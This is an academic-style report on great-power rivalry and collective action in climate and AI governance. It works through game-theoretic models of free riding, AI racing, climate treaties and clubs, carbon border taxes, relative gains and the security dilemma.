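# Great-power rivalry and the failure of collective action in AI and climate governance

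## Collective action problems and the powers involved

Great-power rivalry is competition for power and security among the world's strongest states. Scholars have asked how it affects cooperation on two risks, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Greenhouse gases from any one country warm all countries, and an AI system that escaped human control could do harm far beyond the country that built it. Governments have acknowledged both dangers in signed documents, but most have continued much of the activity that causes them. The usual explanation is that they face a collective action problem, in which each party, acting in its own interest, helps produce an outcome that all of them like less than one they could have reached together.

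### Olson and Hardin

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, even if they are all rational and know exactly what would benefit the group. Many social scientists in the early 1960s had assumed that they would. The problem arises with public goods, which benefit everyone, whether or not they contributed. A stable climate is a public good because no state can keep another from enjoying it. In a large group, a single contribution makes no noticeable difference to the supply of the good, but the contributor bears the full burden of making it. Each member therefore does best by free riding, which means enjoying the good while leaving others to provide it. Olson's favourite evidence was that no major state in modern history has been able to support itself through voluntary contributions instead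 of taxes, despite the force of patriotism.

Olson thought some groups could succeed. If one member gains enough from a collective good to justify providing it alone, the group will probably get at least some of it; he called such a group "privileged". Small groups may also provide the good through bargaining. Such groups still tend to supply too little, and their large members tend to bear a disproportionate share of the burden, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. This may be the most useful part of the book for understanding a world of nearly two hundred very unequal states.

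The biologist Garrett Hardin gave the best-known illustration of a collective action problem in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). Herdsmen share a pasture. Each one who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, because everyone shares the damage. So they all keep adding animals until the pasture fails. Pollution follows the same logic, except that people put something harmful into the commons instead of taking something out. Hardin opened the essay with the judgment that both great powers in the nuclear arms race were gaining military power and losing security.

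Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", as with taxes, but no authority above states can coerce them. Such coercion may not be necessary, however. According to the Wikipedia article *Tragedy of the commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented local communities that managed shared resources without it. It is less clear whether her finding applies to states, because those communities regulated who could use the resource, and nobody can regulate access to the atmosphere in that way.

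### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Game theorists reduce such situations to players, choices and payoffs. Suppose two states each decide whether to cut emissions. Each cut gives both states a benefit of 2, but the state making it also loses 3. In each cell below, State A's payoff comes first.

| | B cuts | B does not cut |
|---|---|---|
| **A cuts** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A does not cut** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

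If B cuts, A gets 1 by cutting and 2 by not cutting. If B does not cut, A gets −1 by cutting and 0 by not cutting. B faces the same choice, so neither cuts and both get 0, though each would get 1 if both cut. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by not cooperating, whatever the other does, even though both prefer mutual cooperation. The outcome in which neither cuts is also an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing only its own choice.

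Real players departed from this prediction early on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) reports that in 1950 the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not always defect. John Nash replied that this did not make defection irrational in a game played once. In a repeated game, a player can reward or punish the other's earlier moves. States deal with each other repeatedly, so a single-round game greatly oversimplifies their position.

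In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each player wants to cooperate if and only if the other does. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, took the story from Rousseau. Hunters who all keep their posts will catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs after a rabbit the others get nothing. No hunter is tempted to cheat a reliable party. A hunter leaves only for fear that somebody else will, perhaps because the other has misunderstood the situation or distrusts a third. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on a possible race between the United States and China to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field), puts numbers on a game of this kind:

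| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A builds** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game has two equilibria, one in which both refrain and one in which both build. On these payoffs, A should refrain if it thinks the chance that B will refrain is above one in nine. If joint restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, that chance would have to be above one in two. *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that verification, which means checking from outside whether a party keeps an agreement, could work even if it were far from perfect. That conclusion depends on the value of 10, which is illustrative rather than measured.

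Some philosophers would not call a pure failure of trust or information a collective action problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* reserves the term for cases where interests conflict and classes failures of information as "coordination problems". The wider sense covers both and suits international politics better, because governments rarely know which kind they face.

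People's preferences can also change the game they are in effect playing. Conditional cooperators do their share only if others do theirs. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gaechter and Fehr let experimental subjects base their contributions to a common fund on what others gave. About half gave more when others gave more, and about a third gave nothing regardless. Two conditional cooperators who face the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma are in effect playing an assurance game, because each likes joint cooperation best.

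### Ten states and one climate

A larger example shows how the number of states affects the problem. Ten identical states each decide whether to cut emissions. Each cut costs the state making it 3.5 units and gives all ten states a benefit of 1 unit each.

| Other states that cut | Payoff from cutting | Payoff from not cutting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 9 |

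A state that cuts alone gives up 3.5 and gains 1, for a net loss of 2.5. If all ten cut, each gains 10 and gives up 3.5, for a net gain of 6.5. If nine cut and one free rides, the free rider gains 9 and the others net 5.5 each. In every row, a state is 2.5 better off not cutting, so in the only equilibrium no state cuts, every state gets zero, and there are no cuts to free ride on.

At least four states must cut before those that do are better off than if none did. This threshold matters for stable coalitions, which are treaty groups that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Conditional promises can also change the payoffs. Suppose nine states announce that they will cut only if the tenth does. The tenth then gets 6.5 if it cuts and zero if it doesn't, so it cuts. But the announcement works only if the tenth believes it, and by carrying out the threat, each of the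 nine would give up the 5.5 it could have had by cutting anyway.

Olson's point about size applies once the states are unequal. If four of the ten merge into one large state, each unit of cutting brings that state a benefit of 4 at a cost of 3.5, so it makes all four of its cuts even if no other state cuts. It gains 2 overall, and the six small states gain 4 each. If there are instead two large states, each made of three of the original ten, a unit of cutting brings either of them a benefit of only 3, which is less than it costs, so neither will act alone. If both act and the four small states do not, each large state gains 7.5. If only one acts, it loses 1.5 and the other gains 9, so the two are again in a prisoner's dilemma. On these assumptions, one dominant power is good for the climate and two evenly matched ones may not be, even without any hostility between them.

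The example fixes the reward for free riding at 2.5 no matter how many states cut. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and Michael Brooks, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, think it more realistic that each further contribution is worth less than the one before, in which case the temptation to free ride grows as cooperation spreads. The example also treats a state as a single person who lives to collect the benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that climate change is a free rider problem among nations that persist over time. But the rich and old people alive today will mostly be dead before the damage arrives, and restraint would not make them better off. A government that answers to them may value joint action at much less than 6.5.

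### Free riding and racing

Climate and AI are both collective action problems, but states tend to fail at them in different ways. The typical problem in climate policy is free riding, where a state does too little in the hope that others will act. With AI it is racing, where a state develops the technology as fast as possible, at the expense of safety, for fear that a rival will get there first. The alternative to racing is pacing, which means developing AI only as fast as safety measures can keep up.

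One way to distinguish free riding from racing out of fear is to ask what a state would do if it were certain that the others would do their part. In the ten-state example, the tenth state would still refuse to cut, because it gains 2.5 by not cutting. A state that races only out of fear would stop. Free riders therefore need a payment or a penalty, while frightened racers need reassurance, some of which verification can supply.

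States can race out of ambition as well as fear. Jervis notes that a prisoner's dilemma gives offensive as well as defensive reasons to defect, and a government that wants the lead for its own sake will continue even if its rival has stopped. The fact that a state is racing therefore doesn't show which game it is in, and much of the argument over AI is about that question. Critics of a pause believe that each state gains by continuing whatever the other does. *The Manhattan Trap* argues instead that a state would refrain if it trusted its rival to refrain. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that either can be right, depending mainly on how bad the two governments think a loss of control would be compared with the value of winning.

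The AI problem also involves some free riding. Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from an uncontrolled system as public because it would fall on both the developer and its rival. So if one state slows down to test its systems, the other benefits from the reduced danger without slowing down itself. However, Olson remarked that military spending can be a public good for one country and a "public bad" for another, and the same may be true of a national lead in AI that has military uses.

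Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) write in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* that scholars generally model climate policy as a free-riding problem, though they themselves think the model is wrong. AI development is usually described as a race. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the Republican Ted Cruz said that America has to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell also spoke of winning against China. De Neufville (2021) points out in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* that a race could bring useful AI sooner but becomes dangerous when the desire to be first conflicts with the general interest in safety.

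It is disputed whether both sides are racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The paper adds that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. As in the stag hunt, a false belief that the other side won't cooperate is enough to make cooperation fail.

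### The powers and their agreements

The United States and China matter most for both risks. They are the two largest emitters of greenhouse gases, and their companies build nearly all of the most capable AI systems. Models of an AI race often have only two players for this reason, and Roussel and colleagues justify the choice by pointing to the immense concentration of computing infrastructure and talent. The European Union negotiates on climate as a bloc and writes AI rules that foreign companies must follow to sell there. India is a large and growing emitter. Russia exports so much oil and gas that it has a stake in slow climate action, and *The Manhattan Trap* counts it, with China, among the nuclear-armed states that might see an American superintelligence project as a threat to their existence.

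Unilateral action is any step that a state takes alone, such as leaving a treaty, imposing a tariff on carbon-intensive imports or restricting exports of advanced chips. The term does not imply bad faith. A state that cuts its emissions without waiting for others also acts unilaterally, and its payoff in the example above is minus 2.5.

This report refers often to two climate treaties and a series of AI summits. The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, adopted in 1992, commits nearly all the world's states to the general aim of preventing dangerous interference with the climate, and later climate treaties were negotiated under it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each party sets its own emissions plan towards a shared limit on warming. These plans are officially called nationally determined contributions, but this report calls them national pledges. The AI summits, which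 began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, are periodic meetings of governments and companies that produce declarations without legal force.

### What counts as evidence

Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions. They can prove that ten states with the payoffs above will not cut, but not that real states have those payoffs. In laboratory games, people face such situations with real money at stake, and survey experiments test how citizens respond to different treaties or pledges. Both methods let researchers change one thing at a time, which they cannot do with historical cases. But the choices of volunteers with a few dollars at stake are a poor guide to how a cabinet will decide about its power stations or its army.

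The record of agreements shows what governments signed, kept and abandoned, but it is weaker evidence of their motives. A government that cuts emissions only slightly may be waiting for others to cut, or its own coal industry may have blocked it, and the two look alike from outside. Researchers use statistical tests to try to separate such explanations by comparing many states over many years. But states choose which treaties to join, so the members may be the ones that would have cut emissions anyway. Aklin and Mildenberger, who combined quantitative data with archives and interviews, judged the support for the free-riding model weak relative to its influence, which puts them at odds with much of the formal theory. Comparing climate with AI can suggest which features make a problem harder to govern, but these are only two cases, and climate has had more than thirty years of treaties while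 AI has had summits only since 2023.

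## Models of climate treaties: who joins and who stays out

Since no higher authority can hold states to a climate treaty, economists have studied self-enforcing agreements, which members keep because doing so serves their own interests. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett argued that such a treaty must make states want both to sign it and to carry it out. Much of the later theory is about how few states would want to join and what might persuade the others.

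### Why four states join

In the ten-state example, a cut costs the state that makes it 3.5 and gives every state 1, so no state cuts alone. The states could instead form a treaty in the three steps that *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1997) describes. First, each state decides whether to join. The members then decide together whether to cut, based on what gives them the most as a group. Finally, each outsider decides whether to cut. States can foresee the later steps, so the solution starts from the last one.

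Countries outside the treaty do not cut emissions, because each is 2.5 better off not cutting, whatever the others do. If all the members cut, each gets the number of members minus 3.5. Members therefore cut only when there are at least four of them, since cutting would lose each member 0.5 in a treaty of three but gain each 0.5 in a treaty of four.

A coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, call these conditions internal and external stability. A treaty of four meets both. If one member leaves, the other three stop cutting emissions, and the state that left gets zero instead of 0.5. A fifth state would get 1.5 by joining, but it gets 4 by staying out. A treaty of five would be unstable because any member could gain by leaving while the other four kept cutting.

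The four members gain 0.5 each and the six outsiders 4 each, for a total of 26. If all ten states cut, they would gain 65 in total. Every state would rather be one of the six outsiders, provided that four others join. Barrett compares this to the game of chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way. His model does not determine which states will join unless they choose in turn. In that case the first six stay out, and the last four join because no other states are left to make the cuts. A state that can convince the others early that it will not join therefore leaves the cuts to them.

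The nine states' threat in the previous section was hard to believe, but the threat inside a treaty of four is believable because, if one member leaves, the other three are better off if they stop cutting emissions. The threat works only when every member is indispensable, which keeps the treaty small.

The number of members depends on how much a cut costs. Here the benefit stays at 1 for each state and only the cost changes:

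| Cost of a cut | States that join | Total gain from the treaty | Total gain if all ten cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 6.5 | 7 | 24.5 | 35 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Barrett's main result is that all ten states join a treaty only when they have almost nothing to gain from it. The pattern also holds in his less pessimistic cases. In one of them, 150 states can all cooperate, but each cut costs the state making it 149 and gives every state 1, so each state's net gain is only 1. With other payoffs, even three states cannot all cooperate.

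Cheaper technology can reduce the total gain from a treaty in this model, as Karp and Simon point out. If the cost of a cut fell from 3.5 to 2.9, three members would be enough to make cutting worthwhile, so the fourth would leave and the total gain would fall from 26 to 21.3.

### When states choose how much to cut

Real governments can cut a little or a lot. Suppose each unit cut still gives every state 1, but a state's total cost rises from 0.5 for one unit to 2 for two, 4.5 for three and 8 for four. A state acting alone cuts one unit. Treaty members also count the benefit to one another, so two members cut two units each, three members cut three units each, and so on.

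In this model, a third state that joins a treaty between two others spends 4 more on its own cuts than if it had stayed out. The two existing members also cut more in response, so total cuts rise by 4 units. Each unit is worth 1 to the new member, so it breaks even. A fourth member would spend 7.5 more for a rise of 6 units, leaving it 1.5 worse off, so the treaty stops at three members. With ten states, it achieves about 12 percent of the gain possible if all ten cooperated.

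Iverson (2024), in *Tiered Climate Clubs*, cites Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) and Barrett (1994) for the general finding that climate coalitions have at most three members. Differences in size between states do little to enlarge them. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, finds that states that differ only in size would form pairs, the largest with the second largest, and so on down. He suggests that the 2014 climate agreement between the United States and China might be an example.

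Karp and Simon think this pessimism rests on a technical assumption. Earlier models assumed the cost of each extra unit of emissions cuts rises at a steady or growing rate. Karp and Simon prove that, under this assumption, no stable treaty can have more than three members if benefits rise in proportion to total cuts. But if the cost of extra units levels off at some point, a treaty of any size can be stable. They think this cost pattern is realistic where a country can choose between technologies, such as replacing coal with gas or solar power.

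To see why, suppose that each state in the ten-state example can make a full cut for 3.5, as before, or a partial cut of 0.45 units for 0.5. A treaty of six is now stable. Its members make full cuts and get 2.5 each. If one left, the other five would switch to partial cuts, and the state that left would get only 2.25. Because the others can fall back on partial cuts, full cuts require all six members. The total gain rises from 26 to 39. However, a treaty of two members making partial cuts is also stable, with a total gain of only 8, and the model does not predict which of the two treaties will form.

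The theory proves that climate treaties are small under a certain kind of cost curve, not that they must be small in general. Karp and Simon knew of no earlier paper in this literature that used any other kind of curve.

### Treaties that last for years

If states care enough about the future, the threat of punishing a defector in later rounds can in principle sustain cooperation among any number of them. Under a strategy called Grim, everyone cooperates until somebody defects, and then nobody ever cooperates again. Barrett doubts that states would carry this out, because after a defection they would all be better off resuming cooperation, and diplomats can always meet and agree to do so. He therefore considers only punishments that the punishing states would not want to negotiate away.

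His preferred strategy, Getting Even, is milder. A state that has defected for one round must cut emissions in the next while the others do not. With the example's payoffs, the offender's cut gives each punisher 1 in that round. If the punishers forgave the offender and everyone cut, each would get the number of states minus 3.5. That is 0.5 with four states, so they would rather punish, but 1.5 with five and 6.5 with ten, so they would rather forgive. A state that foresees forgiveness has little to fear from defecting. Repeated play can therefore sustain full cooperation among at most four states, the same number as before.

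Barrett also applied his model to a dispute about compliance. Abram and Antonia Chayes had argued that states generally keep the treaties they sign without the threat of sanctions. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that states comply so well because the treaties require so little of them. Barrett argued that cheating is a smaller problem than states staying out. A member can do no more harm by cheating than by leaving, so a treaty that deters states from leaving also deters them from cheating. But even full compliance by members would not bring in other states, because no norm obliges a state to sign. A high rate of compliance is therefore poor evidence that a treaty has overcome free riding.

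Real environmental treaties are often larger than these models predict. Harstad reports in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* that they have 25 members on average, and that more than three quarters have over five. Harstad argues that this is because most treaties limit emissions but leave investment in green technology unregulated. A state that invests heavily will face demands for deeper cuts at the next negotiation, so states invest less when that negotiation is close. If one state refuses to take part, the others sign only a short agreement while they wait for it to come back, and a short agreement discourages investment. Refusing therefore does more damage than in the simpler models, which gives the state a reason to join, and under some conditions every state can join. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial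 Cooperation*, find that coalitions can also be large and grow over time when members agree to do less.

Economists disagree about whether payments between states would help. Dutta and Mateen (2025) find that a treaty has at most three members without payments, and half of all states if members can pay outsiders. If outsiders can pay too, everyone may join. Nordhaus fears that payments would make treaties less stable. Suppose three regions share a gain of 300 equally, and a majority can change the split. Two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then make one of them a better offer, and these counteroffers can continue indefinitely.

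### Climate clubs

All the punishments described so far consist of cutting less, which hurts the punishers too. A climate club, a group of states that cut their emissions, avoids this by putting trade penalties on states outside the group. An outsider in the ten-state example gains 2.5 by not cutting, so any penalty above 2.5 makes joining worthwhile. If every outsider faced such a penalty, all ten states would join and share the full gain of 65.

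However, the members have to impose the penalty themselves, and a small club may not have enough trade to make it effective. If each member can impose a penalty of 0.4 on an outsider, four members can impose 1.6, which is too little to attract a fifth. Eight can impose 3.2, which brings in the last two. Clubs of four and ten are both stable, and which one forms depends on whether enough states join at the start.

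Nordhaus tested the idea with a model that divides the world economy into 15 regions, each a country or a group of countries. Members of his club must charge at least an agreed price for each ton of carbon dioxide, and they put the same tariff on all imports from non-members, whether or not the goods are carbon-intensive. He tried four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a ton, with tariffs from 0 to 10 percent. His stability test was stricter than the one above because it required that no group of regions could gain by joining or leaving together.

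Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. Nordhaus also started the model with a coalition of the rich countries with targets under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, and it fell apart every time. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of 2 or 3 percent was enough to bring in every region. At $50, a 5 percent tariff achieved over 90 percent of the possible gains. At $100, the club achieved very little except with the highest tariff, because the cost of membership rises steeply with the carbon price while the penalty for staying out does not. The club therefore works well for moderate emissions cuts, such as the 36 percent that full participation would bring at $50, but badly for deep ones, such as the 72 percent it would bring at $100.

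Nordhaus estimated the United States' incentive to join a climate club, assuming a carbon price of $25 and a club that already included the other high-income countries. Without a tariff on nonmembers, joining would leave the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off. With a 4 percent tariff, joining would leave it $44.1 billion better off. Less than a third of that difference is the penalty it would avoid. The other $36.7 billion is income from its own tariffs on states still outside, which would disappear once everyone had joined.

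The model covers a single period, and Nordhaus left open whether a club could survive the rising carbon prices that an efficient policy would need. He addressed this question in *Dynamic Climate Clubs* (2021) with a multi-period model. In the working-paper version, *Climate Club Futures*, he explains that the single-period results had suggested deep emissions cuts would be difficult for a club to achieve.

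### Border taxes compared with clubs

A carbon border tax, such as the one the European Union has adopted, charges importers for the emissions from making a product, whereas Nordhaus's tariff punishes governments for staying outside a treaty. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, compared the two using a model of 19 countries and regions and 18 industries. For each, they calculated the taxes that would best serve the states imposing them.

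When every state in the model set the carbon tax that served its own interests, adding border taxes cut global emissions by a further 1.3 percent. The best possible carbon taxes worldwide would have cut them by a further 37.6 percent, so border taxes delivered only 3.4 percent of what was achievable. One reason is that the modelled border tax depends on an industry's average emissions, so a single firm gains nothing by becoming cleaner. Another is that most emissions come from industries that trade little. Border taxes also lower the world price of fossil fuels, which leads countries such as Russia and Saudi Arabia to burn more.

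A club did much better, but its success depended on who founded it. For each set of founders, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour looked for the highest carbon price at which every other state would still join:

| Founders | Highest carbon price per ton | Cut in global emissions | Share of the best achievable cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | $36 | 13.4% | 33% |
| EU and United States | $53 | 18.6% | 45% |
| EU, United States and China | $89 | 28.0% | 68% |

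The contrast between 3.4 percent and 33 to 68 percent is somewhat misleading because the two calculations use different baselines. The figure for border taxes leaves out the cuts states would make through their own carbon taxes, while the figures for clubs count every cut since 2014. Measured from 2014, self-interested carbon taxes and border taxes together cut emissions by 6.6 percent. A club founded by the EU alone cuts them by about twice as much, and one founded by all three powers by about four times as much.

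Iverson asks what a few large economies could do if no broad agreement were possible. In a tiered club, a small first tier sets its own carbon price and requires everyone else to charge a fixed fraction of it or face tariffs. Because other states match part of any increase by the first tier, its members gain more from raising their price, so they set it higher. The most likely first tier in the model is the United States and the EU, with the rest of the world charging 43 percent of their price. Global emissions cuts then reach 32 percent of the efficient level, compared with 7 percent without any cooperation and 9 percent with an ordinary club of the same two members. Iverson acknowledges the objection that this is "neocolonial bullying" of poorer countries, but replies that those countries would gain the most.

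### Retaliation and the largest states

These results depend heavily on how outsiders respond to a tariff. Nordhaus assumes that they will not retaliate, and he proposes changes to trade law that would allow the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation. This convenient assumption requires a large state that refused to join to respect a rule made for the members' benefit. He warns that such a club could endanger the world trading system, and he presents his results as an extended example, not as a proposal for a treaty.

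Farrokhi and Lashkaripour do let outsiders retaliate with the tariffs that serve them best, and every state still joins. However, they assume that the founders will stay. They check that each founder is better off than before the club existed, but not whether it would gain by leaving while the others kept the club going. In the ten-state example, each member of a treaty of five is 1.5 better off than with no treaty, yet any of them would gain by leaving. The finding that a club of the EU, the United States and China could achieve 68 percent of the best cut therefore depends on the three being committed to the club, which the model assumes and does not show.

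Iverson finds that the United States and the EU would gain by leading but that China would not. Retaliation never occurs in the model, because the first tier demands only as much as other states will accept without a trade war. Iverson assumes that this limit rises in proportion to the first tier's share of the world economy and calls the formula ad hoc. The results depend heavily on the formula, since the same two leaders could bring about fully efficient cuts if others would match 93 percent of their price. Iverson also considers a leader that is "too big to punish", a phrase an earlier study applied to the United States. If the first tier cannot discipline its own members, global cuts fall from 32 to 16 percent of the efficient level.

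The great powers would also disagree about the terms. Nordhaus calculates that if a ton of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide, the carbon price that suits China best is $14, compared with $28 for the United States and $38 for the EU. Across his 40 combinations of carbon price and tariff, excluding those with no tariff, the EU joined in 83 percent, the United States in 70 percent, China in 63 percent and India in 53 percent. These percentages show how sensitive each region is to the terms, not how likely it is to join a real club.

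In all three models, a government maximises national welfare and has no interest in how a rival fares. Nordhaus says that he leaves out partisan, ideological and short-sighted behaviour. A government that would accept a loss to avoid depending on a rival, or one that answers to its coal industry, might stay out when the model predicts that it would join. The models also cannot show that free riding is the reason real treaties are weak, because they assume the temptation to free ride.

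### Catastrophic thresholds

In the models so far, each extra ton of emissions does about as much damage as the last. The climate may instead have thresholds beyond which the damage suddenly becomes catastrophic. Barrett also modelled this case and concluded that a known threshold can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, but that uncertainty about the threshold's location can turn it back into a prisoner's dilemma.

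Suppose that a catastrophe will cost each of the ten states 20 unless all ten cut. If the other nine cut, the tenth gets 6.5 by cutting and minus 11 by not cutting, so it cuts. If any of the others does not cut, the catastrophe will happen anyway, and a state is 2.5 better off not cutting. Each state therefore wants to cut if and only if all the others do, as in an assurance game. A treaty that takes effect only once all ten have ratified it would solve the problem, because no state would risk anything by signing and none would want to leave.

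If cuts by eight of the ten states were enough, the states would also have to agree on which two could stay out. There are 45 possible groups of eight, and every state would prefer not to cut. Nordhaus, who left thresholds out of his own model, notes that many different combinations of cuts could avoid a catastrophe. He thinks such an arrangement might survive one state leaving, but not several states joining and leaving at once.

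Now suppose nobody knows how many cuts are needed, and every number from one to ten is equally likely. Each cut then lowers the chance of catastrophe by a tenth, which is worth 2 to each state. With the ordinary benefit of 1, a state gains 3 from its own cut but pays 3.5. It does better by not cutting whatever the others do, so the states are back in a prisoner's dilemma in which nobody cuts and catastrophe is certain. A treaty would have only two stable members, because two are now enough to make cutting worthwhile and a third does better by staying out. Their cuts would leave an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. If catastrophe cost each state more than 25, every state would cut even without a treaty.

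Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does not have this effect. If each state might lose either 10 or 30, with equal probability, the average loss is still 20, and states that go by the average will make the same choices as before. Their choices depend on how precisely scientists can locate the threshold. If scientists could establish that it lay somewhere between four cuts and ten, each of the last seven cuts would lower the chance of catastrophe by a seventh. That would be worth nearly 2.9 to each state, enough to make the tenth state cut if the other nine did. Laboratory experiments have tested whether people behave in this way. But neither the experiments nor the models can show whether the real climate has such a threshold, or how precisely anyone could locate it before crossing it.

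## Theories of how rivalry between great powers changes the problem

Many scholars of international relations doubt that great powers can safely be as indifferent to their rivals' gains as the treaty models assume. They have proposed four ways rivalry makes shared problems harder to solve. A state may compare its gains with its rival's, mistake the rival's precautions for threats, wait for the rival to provide a public good, or distrust the rival's promises because the balance of power is changing.

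### Relative gains

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, criticised the view that international institutions can get self-interested states to cooperate. He defended realism, which holds that states must see to their own survival because no higher authority will protect them. A partner that gains more from an agreement may later turn the difference into military or bargaining power. States therefore care about relative gains, meaning what they gain compared with a rival, and may refuse an agreement that would make them better off.

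Suppose two states each choose between restraint and racing:

| | B refrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If each state cares only about its own payoff, this is an assurance game. If each instead subtracts a fraction w of its rival's payoff from its own, joint restraint is worth 4 − 4w, but racing against a restrained rival is still worth 3 because the rival gets nothing. Restraint is therefore a best reply to restraint only if 4 − 4w is at least 3, or w is at most 0.25. If the rival races, racing is worth 2 − 2w and restraint is worth −3w, so racing is the better reply whatever the value of w.

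When w is above 0.25, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both would still prefer joint restraint to joint racing as long as w is below 1. The assurance game has therefore become a prisoner's dilemma, although the material payoffs have not changed.

| w | Both refrain | Race alone | Refrain alone | Both race | Confidence needed to refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
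| 0.1 | 3.6 | 3 | −0.3 | 1.8 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 3 | −0.6 | 1.6 | 92% |
| 0.25 | 3 | 3 | −0.75 | 1.5 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | −1.5 | 1 | Racing is always better |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 | Racing is always better |

The last column shows how likely a state must think its rival is to show restraint before it should do the same. Even a mild concern for relative gains makes restraint harder to sustain. At w = 1 the game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is always the other's loss, and joint restraint is worth no more than joint racing.

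Grieco put the idea slightly differently, defining a state's utility as V − k(W − V), where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's and k measures how much the state minds the gap between them. This gives the same choices as the example if w = k/(1 + k), so the threshold of w = 0.25 corresponds to k = 1/3.

The threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. In the game from *The Manhattan Trap*, joint restraint is worth 10 and building superintelligence alone only 2, so joint restraint remains an equilibrium until w exceeds 0.8. Snidal (1991) likewise concluded in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that relative gains matter much less if the game is not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. A government that believed an AI race would end in disaster for everyone would prefer to race only if it cared almost as much about its rival's losses as about its own gains.

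Snidal's better-known finding is that the effect weakens as the number of states grows. Suppose an agreement gives A a gain of 1 and B a gain of 2, and A subtracts 0.6 of its rivals' average gain from its own. If B is A's only rival, the agreement is worth −0.2 to A, so A refuses it. If A has nine rivals and the other eight gain nothing, their average gain is only 0.22, and the agreement is worth about 0.87 to A.

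In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoid the realist argument, and Snidal answered with a further proof that did not rely on the disputed assumptions. Mosher (2003) argued in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* that the result still depended on two inaccurate assumptions. In the example above, A spreads its concern evenly over nine rivals. If it fears only B, the other eight make no difference and A still refuses. Snidal accepted that relative gains may affect cooperation when a few states are most central. His finding is therefore more reassuring about a climate conference of nearly two hundred states than about the United States and China.

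The political scientist Robert Powell questioned whether states have a fixed taste for relative gains, and traced the concern to their circumstances instead. When force is a realistic option, a partner can use its extra gains to threaten or attack, so even a state that wants only its own welfare must watch the gap. The same state can ignore the gap if fighting would be too damaging. On this view, w changes with military technology and the state of relations, so a model that treats it as a constant will be misleading. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), which draws on Powell, adds that gains are inherently relative when states divide a disputed good. When India accepts the status quo in a dispute with China, China keeps what it has and India gets less than it wants, even if goodwill follows.

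### The security dilemma

Two states can also threaten each other without either wanting to get ahead. Jervis defines the security dilemma as the problem that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain's foreign secretary complained that a superior German fleet would allow Germany to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. But the British often overlooked that their own navy threatened German trade and colonies.

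The severity of the dilemma depends on two things in Jervis's account. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. The other is whether a state that prepares to defend itself looks different from one that prepares to attack. Together they give four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors. | A dilemma remains, but peaceful states can often all be secure. |
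| **Preparations look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. States get some warning. | Doubly stable. |

Suppose a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on attack with 50 cents of defence. If the rival spends an extra $100, the state needs $50 to restore its security, the rival answers with $25, and the race dies out. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.50, the responses are $150, $225 and so on, and the race accelerates. Jervis thinks most periods of history belong in the top right of the table, because attacking has usually been harder than defending.

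Leaders' beliefs about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage matter as much as the weapons themselves. In 1914, European leaders thought that whoever attacked first would win quickly. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

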